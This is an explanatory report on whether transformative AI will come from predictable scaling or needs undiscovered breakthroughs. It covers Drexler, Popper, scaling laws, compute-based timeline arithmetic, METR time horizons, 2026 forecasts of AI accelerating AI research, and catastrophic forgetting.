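# Breakthroughs or predictable engineering: forecasting transformative computing

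## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Technological forecasting means predicting what machines people will be able to build, and when. Forecasters disagree about whether engineers can extend existing methods to reach computing powerful enough to reshape society, or must wait for discoveries that nobody can yet describe. Most of the present argument is about artificial intelligence (AI), though people have had much the same argument about rockets and molecular machines.

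In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, sided with predictable engineering. He wrote that AI systems grow more capable as their makers give them more computing power, that over a decade of evidence supports this pattern, and that if it holds for another year or two, the likely result is what he calls Powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now runs the company AMI Labs, told an audience in Paris that September that large language models are not a workable way to reach human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models because of the risks, and he argued that such models cannot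 become what Amodei fears.

Yann LeCun gave his reasons again in Seoul in October. He said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict what an action will lead to (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) describes his conclusion as a forecast that the next breakthrough will come from systems that can understand and act in the physical world, not from ever-larger language models.

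Both claims could be true, because a machine might upend an economy without thinking much like a person. Amodei's claim is about how powerful a machine would be if the pattern continues, while LeCun's is about how much it would resemble a human mind. Much of the dispute depends on definitions, so the terms need defining first.

### Terms

Transformative computing is computing technology whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Amodei makes the same comparison when he describes what he expects of AI. The definition does not specify what kind of machine would produce these effects. Advanced AI is the main candidate, and quantum computing is useful to compare with it. Quantum computing uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot do in any practical time.

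Foreseeable engineering is progress by extending methods whose principles people already know, such as building larger systems or smaller components. A breakthrough, as this report uses the word, is a discovery whose content nobody could have specified in advance and without which a goal stays out of reach. Newspapers use the word more loosely, for any striking result. A clever method that helps engineers reach a goal sooner is not a breakthrough in this report's sense if they would have reached the goal anyway, however much the method surprises them.

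Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training a network means repeatedly passing data through it and slightly changing the parameters each time to reduce its errors. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers.

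Scaling means improving a system by giving it more compute, data or parameters without changing its basic method. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method gets the same test score with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled. A company can buy more compute, but it can't raise efficiency until someone invents a better method.

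A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI vary widely, and two forecasts that seem to contradict each other sometimes differ only in the definition used. AGI and transformative computing overlap but are not the same, since a system with large gaps in its abilities might still change an economy.

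A paradigm is a basic method on which a period of progress rests. The current paradigm in AI is deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Trend extrapolation is forecasting by assuming that a measured rate of change will continue. Such forecasts are wrong when the trend turns out to be the steep middle of an S-curve, a path of growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. They are also wrong when there is a discontinuity, a jump in performance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate.

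### Drexler on science and engineering

The American engineer Eric Drexler offered a way to tell beforehand whether a goal needs a breakthrough in his book about nanotechnology (the construction of devices atom by atom), *Engines Of Creation* (1986). He distinguished predicting new scientific findings from predicting what known science makes possible, which people tend to lump together as "predicting technology". Nobody can predict the content of new science, because stating a future finding would mean already knowing it. But an engineer can check a design that rests on known science against physical law long before anyone has the tools to build it.

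Drexler's best illustration is protein folding. Proteins are chains of small molecules, and the shape a chain folds into determines what the protein does. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a long natural chain would fold, and some had despaired of designing proteins soon. Drexler thought they had confused a scientific problem with an engineering one. Scientists want to work out how natural proteins fold, and there is no reason for that to be easy, because the only requirement is that the chains fold correctly, "not that they fold in a way obvious to people". An engineer who wants to design a chain that folds predictably is free to pick an easy case. By then biochemical engineers had built chains of a few dozen pieces that folded as planned, and had designed from scratch a protein that behaved like a toxin in bee venom.

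In his book *Radical Abundance*, Drexler later explained why a designer can get by with less knowledge than a scientist. Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering* reproduces the passage. At most one of several plausible theories of the same thing can be right, but several designs can all work. A theory should be precise, and a single failed prediction can refute it, while a design can include a margin of safety that covers what the designer does not know. So an engineer may be right that something can be built with a half-understood subject, even if a scientist disagrees.

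Drexler used the term exploratory engineering for systematically working out what known physical law permits, without regard to who will build it or when. His model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed by calculation about a century ago that rockets could carry people beyond the Earth. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler compared technology to a race towards limits set by natural law. He argued that one can predict the finish line, but not the runners' path or pace.

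Drexler uses Leonardo da Vinci as a historical test case. Leonardo's ball bearings were sound, and engineers eventually built similar ones, but his aircraft would not have flown. A craftsman of the time could see and test the mechanics of a bearing by hand, whereas designing a wing required an understanding of lift and drag that nobody had. The example supports Drexler's distinction but also shows that it can be hard to apply. Leonardo drew both machines with the same care, and presumably he could not tell which one depended on science he lacked. AI forecasters are in a similar position. Tsiolkovsky could calculate with Newton's mechanics, but engineers have no comparable theory for predicting how much intelligence a given design will have.

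### Popper on future knowledge

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a practical limit on prediction in his foreword to Drexler's book. He argued that anyone who could see the details of a distant technology clearly could probably build it much sooner. The philosopher Karl Popper had made a stricter argument of the same kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against historicism, his term for doctrines, above all Marxism, that claim to have found the laws of historical development.

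Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the steps of an argument from Popper's preface. First, the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Second, we cannot predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history, and a theory of history that promises such predictions is impossible. The argument depends mainly on the second step. Popper thought it nearly self-evident that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow, but he admitted that this was not a proof. The proof he had in mind, published in 1982, was meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

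*Popper and the Course of History*, published by Mises Wire, objects that the short version of Popper's argument is true only by definition. Popper counts as future knowledge only what people do not have now, so nobody has it now. Similarly, a professor could correctly tell a class that they cannot know the answers to the questions they do not know the answers to, but this would not establish that the exam contains any such questions. The article also mentions, but does not pursue, the milder complaint that people can foresee a discovery in outline. Early in the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without any idea of how to make a set.

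The milder complaint matters more for forecasting. Popper's argument implies that a forecaster cannot describe the missing idea before someone discovers it, but it does not show that an idea is missing, which is what Amodei and LeCun dispute. In the preface, Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and said that he had refuted historical prediction only so far as new knowledge affects the outcome. One might also predict that somebody will make a certain kind of discovery by a certain date without knowing what it will be, a possibility that his argument leaves open and that he did not discuss there.

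Popper would have been suspicious of most attempts to fill that gap, because they rely on trends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his distinction between a law, which holds everywhere, and a trend, which describes one stretch of history. A trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so it needs explaining before anyone bases a prediction on it. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, unlike human society. By this standard Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a trend despite its name. The scaling laws to which Amodei appeals are harder to classify. They have the form Popper approved of (if developers add this much compute, errors will fall by that much), but researchers have fitted them to past systems, and extending them to much larger ones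 assumes that the same conditions hold.

### Possible, by what route, and when

The economist Robin Hanson admired Drexler but criticized him on timing. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a 2013 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he accepted that physical law permits full nanotechnology. He objected that this tells us very little about how soon anyone will have it, and warned that "one shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance". Drexler's conclusions, he argued, would hold equally well if technology grew at its current rate for another few centuries before reaching physical limits, or if growth fell to a tenth of that rate and went on for millennia. Yet Drexler wrote as though the technology would arrive suddenly and perhaps soon. Hanson could find no argument for this beyond the fact that someone who already had full nanotechnology could do many things quickly.

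Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines Of Creation* the field had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, those percentages would leave about 60 to 240 years, which only roughly matches his range, and he asked experts for better estimates. A reader replied that Hanson was assuming human minds would do the work, and that capable machine intelligence could shorten the time.

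The criticism holds up better than the number. Drexler had conceded that the pace is unpredictable, but in the first chapter of *Engines Of Creation* he also wrote that once advanced molecular machines exist, "progress will become swift and dramatic". Nothing in his method supports that claim about pace.

Hanson and Drexler agreed about whether the technology was possible but disagreed about when it would arrive. Amodei and LeCun disagree about the route. LeCun thinks machines could come to understand the world, and he is building what he thinks is a better way to get there. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. For example, they often reason that LLMs cannot become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm, so it must be far off. Scott Alexander disputes the last step in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He argues that even if LLMs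 are the wrong route, the date depends on how much of a new paradigm is needed, and a small change might come soon.

How far anyone can forecast a date depends on what stands in the way, and obstacles come in three kinds.

Forecasting is easiest when engineers know the method and need more resources. AI chips now calculate roughly 60,000 times faster than they did 20 years ago, while the memory that feeds them has sped up only about 100 times, according to the computer scientist Lee Jae-wook in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Scientists weigh what AI really knows at Daesung science forum*. The chips sit idle waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Engineers know how to relieve it with high-bandwidth memory, which is faster and more expensive, so forecasting progress depends mostly on factories and money.

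Sometimes people can state the goal but do not have the method. LeCun wants to build a machine that foresees the physical results of its actions, which is an example, at least if he is right about LLMs. His company is working on a candidate method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Alliancy explains that it builds an internal representation of its surroundings, whereas an LLM learns to predict the next word. Nobody can yet say whether it will work. This is the situation Popper had in mind, in which a forecaster can describe what success would look like but not how it will come about.

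The worst obstacle for a forecaster is one that nobody has noticed, and the only examples are past ones. In the late 1970s, memory chips began to lose stored data at random, and engineers at Intel traced the errors to radiation from traces of uranium and thorium in the chips' packaging. Chip makers had not been working on the problem because they did not know they had it. It turned out to be manageable, but nobody could have included it in a schedule beforehand. The most a forecaster can do is look at how often such surprises have upset earlier plans and leave room for them.

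People's views on transformative AI depend roughly on which of these obstacles they think remain. Some forecasters think the methods already exist and the main shortage is resources, so measured trends in compute, efficiency and performance are enough to make a forecast. Others, including LeCun, think something undiscovered is missing and that no amount of scaling will supply it. A third group accepts that nobody can foresee a particular breakthrough, but thinks breakthroughs as a whole happen regularly enough to support a forecast.

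## The case that measured trends are enough

People who think the methods already exist point first to the record Amodei cites of more than a decade of gains from scaling. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents the argument as a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer says that test performance rose steadily as compute grew by eight orders of magnitude, so it will probably keep rising over the next eight. The Believer adds that anyone who expects a hard limit between mediocre and advanced reasoning has to explain why no such limit appeared earlier, before the models showed any common sense. The Believer has no full theory of why scaling works, but replies that steam engines ran for a century before anyone properly understood thermodynamics.

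That reply would not have satisfied Popper, who wanted a trend explained before anyone relied on it. But the argument has become more exact since the 1990s, as its defenders have moved from comparing computers with brains to measuring the effects of training.

### From the speed of a brain to the cost of training one

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known early forecasts in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, which researchers understood well enough to compare with computer vision programs, and estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the same work. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, based on the falling price of computing.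 The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10^16 calculations per second, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029.

Moravec's hardware forecast turned out well. The best consumer graphics cards now do roughly 10^14 operations per second. But a fast computer needs the right program to do anything intelligent, and Moravec and Kurzweil had less evidence about where that program would come from. Moravec thought programs would improve as researchers got faster machines, and Kurzweil expected engineers to learn the brain's methods by scanning it.

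Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), gave a reason to expect AI programs to improve as hardware does. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then a general method overtook those programs by using far more compute, either to search through possibilities or to learn from data. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' expertise mattered less than they had hoped.

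If Sutton is right, forecasters can worry less about which insights into language or vision are still missing and more about how much compute will be available. But his lesson is less useful for forecasting than it looks, because he picked out the winning methods after they had won, and somebody still had to invent them.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned the idea into a dated forecast for transformative AI (TAI) in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She used biology to estimate the compute needed to train a mind, which is far more than the compute needed to run one, as Moravec had estimated. Her lowest anchor was the calculation a human brain does while growing up, which is about 10^15 FLOP per second for roughly a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Her highest was all the calculation done by every nervous system in the evolutionary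 history that led to humans, about 10^41 FLOP. She weighted these and four anchors in between, projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, attacked this forecasting method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the compute required depends on how AGI is built, and the approach that eventually works will probably be one that nobody had when the forecast was made. He thought AGI would probably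 come sooner than Cotra's median.

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the anchors mainly for putting rough bounds on the date. He thought better methods might bring AI earlier, but would be surprised if engineers needed much more computation than evolution had used. This defence is reasonable, but he concedes a good deal by making it, because bounds of 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP allow almost any date this century. In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate to about 2040.

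In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast on comparisons between successive language models rather than with the brain. He judged that AI had advanced from the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 in 2019 to that of a clever high-school student with GPT-4 in 2023. He attributed the gain to more compute, better algorithmic efficiency and what he called "unhobbling", changes such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools. He expected a jump of similar size by 2027, which he thought made AGI by that year strikingly plausible, and he wrote that believing this required only a belief in straight lines on a graph.

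Amodei's company, Anthropic, has made the most specific forecast. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the White House science office in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines. Redwood, an AI safety research group, was sceptical. Amodei's later call for a slowdown is based on the same trend.

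### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws are the best evidence that more resources bring predictable gains. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential ones for language models in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave them their most familiar form in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.
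- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of scaling removes it.
- A/N^a is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size. N is the number of parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra error that comes from limited training data. D is the number of tokens.

Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models of different sizes and chose the constants that best fitted the results: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the size term 0.083 and the data term 0.163. Adding E gives a total error of 1.94. If engineers multiply both the parameters and the data by ten, which takes a hundred times as much compute, the total falls to 1.81. That removes about half of the error above E, which is the part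 that scaling can reduce. Another hundredfold increase in compute would remove about half of what was left.

The constants are less certain than they look. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024 and put E at about 1.82. But the general form has held up well in practice. Patel cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the company says it predicted the finished model's performance from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. In November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record of how its models' perplexity had improved and proposed that companies use perplexity to pace their work. Perplexity is another way to express the same prediction error. An error of 1.94 is a perplexity of about seven, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens.

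The formula does not connect an error of 1.81 with the ability to prove a theorem or run a business. Patel's Skeptic points out that language models already predict text better than people do, so if low prediction error amounted to general intelligence, they would already have it.

Researchers have had mixed success in predicting performance on particular tasks from compute. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published attempts and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. In the rest, performance jumped suddenly, levelled off, got worse or followed no clear pattern. But later that year Jakub Krajewski and colleagues found that simple curves could predict accuracy on several popular tests directly from training compute, provided that developers kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed. Performance on some tasks is therefore predictable under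 controlled conditions, but nobody has a general rule for identifying those tasks in advance.

A curve can fit the data and still mislead. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave an example from an earlier generation of programs that write code. Increasing the training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of working programs from about 65 to 75 per cent, and the fitted curve implied that a trillion-dollar model would reach only 90 per cent. But the best recorded scores were already above those figures, because users had found better ways to apply existing models than the one the curve described.

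A 2026 forecast for a different measure was also too cautious. *Think Fast* measured how long a task language models could do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach thirty minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, tested OpenAI's new model and put it at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure, but even 15 minutes is more than twice the 2028 forecast.

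The alternative is to predict a broad index instead of single tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is part of a series of forecasts by AI Futures Project, a group that models when AI will automate AI research. By August, the group's model converted training compute into ECI, adding a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. In a note to that version, AI Futures Project admitted that it had become increasingly doubtful to treat training compute as the only number that determines capability. Companies now spend compute on several kinds of training and on letting finished models think for longer.

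### How many years away

With a target in FLOP, the date follows from simple arithmetic:

years = log(R/E0) / log(g)

R is the compute that transformative AI would require, E0 is the compute used in today's largest training run (unrelated to the E in the scaling law), and g is the factor by which compute grows each year. The formula gives the number of years it takes to get from E0 to R at that rate. In September 2025, Epoch's largest published estimate for a training run was 5×10^26 FLOP.

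The value of g depends on what one counts. Training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly threefold a year. Together, these give growth of up to about 15-fold a year in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods. If companies stopped paying for larger runs and only efficiency kept improving, g would be roughly 3.

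| Compute required (R) | Years at g = 15 | Years at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 7.1 | 17.4 |

Counting from September 2025, the earliest of these dates is mid-2028 and the latest is early 2043. Two forecasters can both arrive at about 2032, one by expecting fast growth and a high requirement, the other by expecting slow growth and a low requirement.

The forecast dates depend much more on R than on E0. If the largest run were twice as big as estimated, the dates would move by three months at g = 15 and less than eight months at g = 3. Each extra factor of ten in R adds ten months at g = 15 and more than two years at g = 3, and plausible values of R differ by many factors of ten. Patel's Skeptic uses what he calls "handwavy scaling curves" to estimate that it would take 10^35 FLOP to train a model whose scientific papers would be indistinguishable from a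 person's. With Cotra's highest anchor, 10^41 FLOP, the formula gives about 12 years at g = 15 and 30 years at g = 3. The run in Epoch's estimate used 500 times as much compute as her lowest anchor, a human childhood, without producing AGI.

A forecaster can get E0 and a fair estimate of g from measured trends, but no trend measures R. They can only guess R from an analogy with the brain or a judgement about what prediction error a sufficiently capable model would have. R also changes when methods change, which was Yudkowsky's complaint. LeCun's disagreement with Amodei can be expressed as a disagreement about R. If LLMs cannot do what is needed at any size, R is infinite for that method and the formula gives no date.

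### Limits on data, power and money

Growth at 15 a year also needs inputs that may run short, and people worried about data first. Patel's Skeptic calculated in 2023 that a run of 10^35 FLOP would need 100,000 times more good text than existed, because the most efficient way to use extra compute puts half of it into more data. The Believer answered that models would make their own data by attempting problems with checkable answers and learning from the correct attempts. Amodei had told Patel that data would probably not block progress, but would not say why. Patel himself gave a 70 per cent chance to AGI by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware, and a 30 per cent chance to the Skeptic being right.

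The Believer was right about this at least in mathematics and programming. From late 2024, companies used reinforcement learning to train models to reason their way to checkable answers, and the models' scores rose sharply. This doesn't clearly support either side. The trend continued, as its defenders had predicted, but because researchers got a kind of training to work that had not worked before. Data may still be a constraint in tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, thinks modelling this constraint properly would push his dates back a little.

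Electricity and chip supply set a more physical limit. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch concluded that these were the tightest constraints, but that companies could probably carry out a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. Five years of threefold annual gains in efficiency would make such a run equivalent to roughly 5×10^31 FLOP, which is well past 10^30 but still about 2,000 times short of 10^35. Companies could therefore reach R within these limits if it is near the bottom of the range, but not if it is near the top.

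Money has been less of a problem than many people expected. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Most of this acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue was growing tenfold a year and becoming a larger share of the total. AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's growth to slow, and uses fivefold to sevenfold a year as its current rate.

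However, no company can keep multiplying its spending for long. If the price of a training run started at $1 billion and tripled every year, it would reach $1 trillion in just over six years, a little under one per cent of the world's yearly output. Aschenbrenner accepted this and concluded that if AGI did not come by about 2030, it might take much longer. The argument from trends is therefore strongest for the next few years and weakens quickly after that.

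### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, devised a measure that is closer to useful work than prediction error. Its researchers collected tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and paid skilled people to do them, with bonuses for speed or success. They defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded, a type of average that keeps one very slow person from dominating. Then they gave the same tasks to language models and fitted a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on this curve is 50 per cent. This length is the time a person needs for the task, and the model may finish much sooner.

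GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was about two seconds. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The estimated doubling time depends on which years are included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. Fits to all the data since 2019 have given between 196 and 207 days.

That choice of window greatly changes a forecast. A horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold in a year, while one that doubles every 207 days grows 3.4-fold. Starting from 16 hours, a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) would be about 20 months away at the faster rate and about four years away at the slower one. A forecaster can't choose between these rates from the measurements alone, because the choice depends on whether the speedup that began in 2024 will last, and that depends on what caused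 it.

METR said in May 2026 that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The suite contains very few tasks that long, so it provides almost no data on where the best models' success rate falls to one half, and one or two extra successes can move the estimate by many hours. METR therefore reported only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested that spring, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

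METR has measured the slope of its trend well, but it is also unclear what horizon would matter. AI Futures Project calls this a huge weakness of forecasts built on the measure, and adds that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to a machine that can replace a programmer. The same problem arises with R.

### How one group's dates moved in 2026

The group wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, and has since published revisions to its forecast. Its predicted dates first moved later, then earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind the original scenario had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI along the way.

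In April 2026 the group moved its dates back towards the present. Its main milestone was then the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to the middle of 2030. The group had measured time horizons growing faster than expected, doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo had also made a judgement, because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much, to lower R, the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

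By August they had found a way to depend less on time horizons. They estimated how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, which they call coding uplift, and assumed that the amount by which it exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2 and that the excess doubles every five months, and he set the threshold for an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. Forecasts based on company revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates.

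Kokotajlo found the agreement striking. It is some evidence, but weaker than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all three estimates himself. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The estimate of present uplift was especially rough. It drew on a METR experiment that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 and on an Anthropic staff survey in which the average answer was 4. METR thought its own figures were too low because of who had volunteered.

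### Evidence since October 2026

In November the dates moved again because of a study from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI doing research work.

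Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes would help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that, according to METR, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. By that description, Anthropic had not yet built the Nobel-level system it had forecast for late 2026 or early 2027.

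If the finding is right, it undermines the assumption that g stays constant. Doubling the speed of progress doubles log(g), which halves every answer the formula gives. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the study, worked out what this would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Compute was growing at its old rate, so efficiency gains must have sped up two- to threefold to supply the whole increase. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI did not provide, so she estimated that their labour must have sped up even more, perhaps tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported a twelvefold gain. She wrote that if the process compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she called the extrapolation naive.

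In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to revise the AI Futures dates. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under half. He thought many people were correcting their earlier failure to believe the companies.

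Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from data released by OpenAI and Google. He looked at the length of tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time in those companies' actual research. At OpenAI that length grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied, and the gap was widening. He argued that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult, because their designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

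His evidence does not quite contradict METR's. He used little or no Anthropic data, because he thought Anthropic had released too little of it, and METR's headline figure comes from benchmark scores. Models could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks while improving only slowly at long, messy projects. In that case, the acceleration would be weaker evidence of when AI can run research by itself, the milestone AI Futures forecasts.

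AGI forecasters have almost no resolved predictions against which to check their methods, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction. A forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 could supply one, but only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The AI Futures forecasters assume that nobody will, while Amodei and others are calling for a slowdown. If companies did slow down and 2027 passed without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the miss would be weak evidence about whether the trend had been a good guide.

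## The case that something undiscovered is missing

Ilya Sutskever, whose research helped start the scaling era, accepts that scaling reliably improves AI systems but doubts that it leads to AGI. He co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an "age of research", when people tried many ideas to see what worked. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies mostly put more data and compute into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Companies liked this approach because they knew it would give them a better model, whereas money spent on research might give them nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that AI is back in an age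 of research, but with much bigger computers.

Sutskever clarified within days that he did not expect progress to stall, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article about people pursuing alternatives to LLMs, likewise concedes there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

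Higher test scores refute this claim only if the tests measure whatever is missing. Its defenders therefore have to explain what LLMs cannot do and why more training would not fix it.

### Learning after training

Unlike a person in a new job, an LLM does not get better at its work month by month, because its developers stop changing its parameters once training ends. It can use whatever a user puts into a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters.

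Developers could keep training the model on each day's work, but they would run into a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of parameters. Each training step adjusts those parameters to reduce the error on the current examples, and nothing in the basic procedure protects what the network learned from earlier ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other digits, then rapidly forgot those sums as it learned to add two.

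James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a partial remedy in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). They added a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

- L_new is the error on the new task.
- θ_i is the current value of parameter i, and θ_i* is the value it had after the old task.
- F_i estimates how much performance on the old task depends on that parameter.
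- λ sets how strongly to protect the old task.

One training method heavily penalizes changes to parameters that are important for earlier tasks and lets the others change freely. A network trained this way learned several Atari games in turn and kept much of its skill at the earlier ones. But each new task restricts more parameters, which leaves fewer free for the next. Developers can instead mix old examples in with the new ones, but the computing resources this requires grow with the amount the model has to retain.

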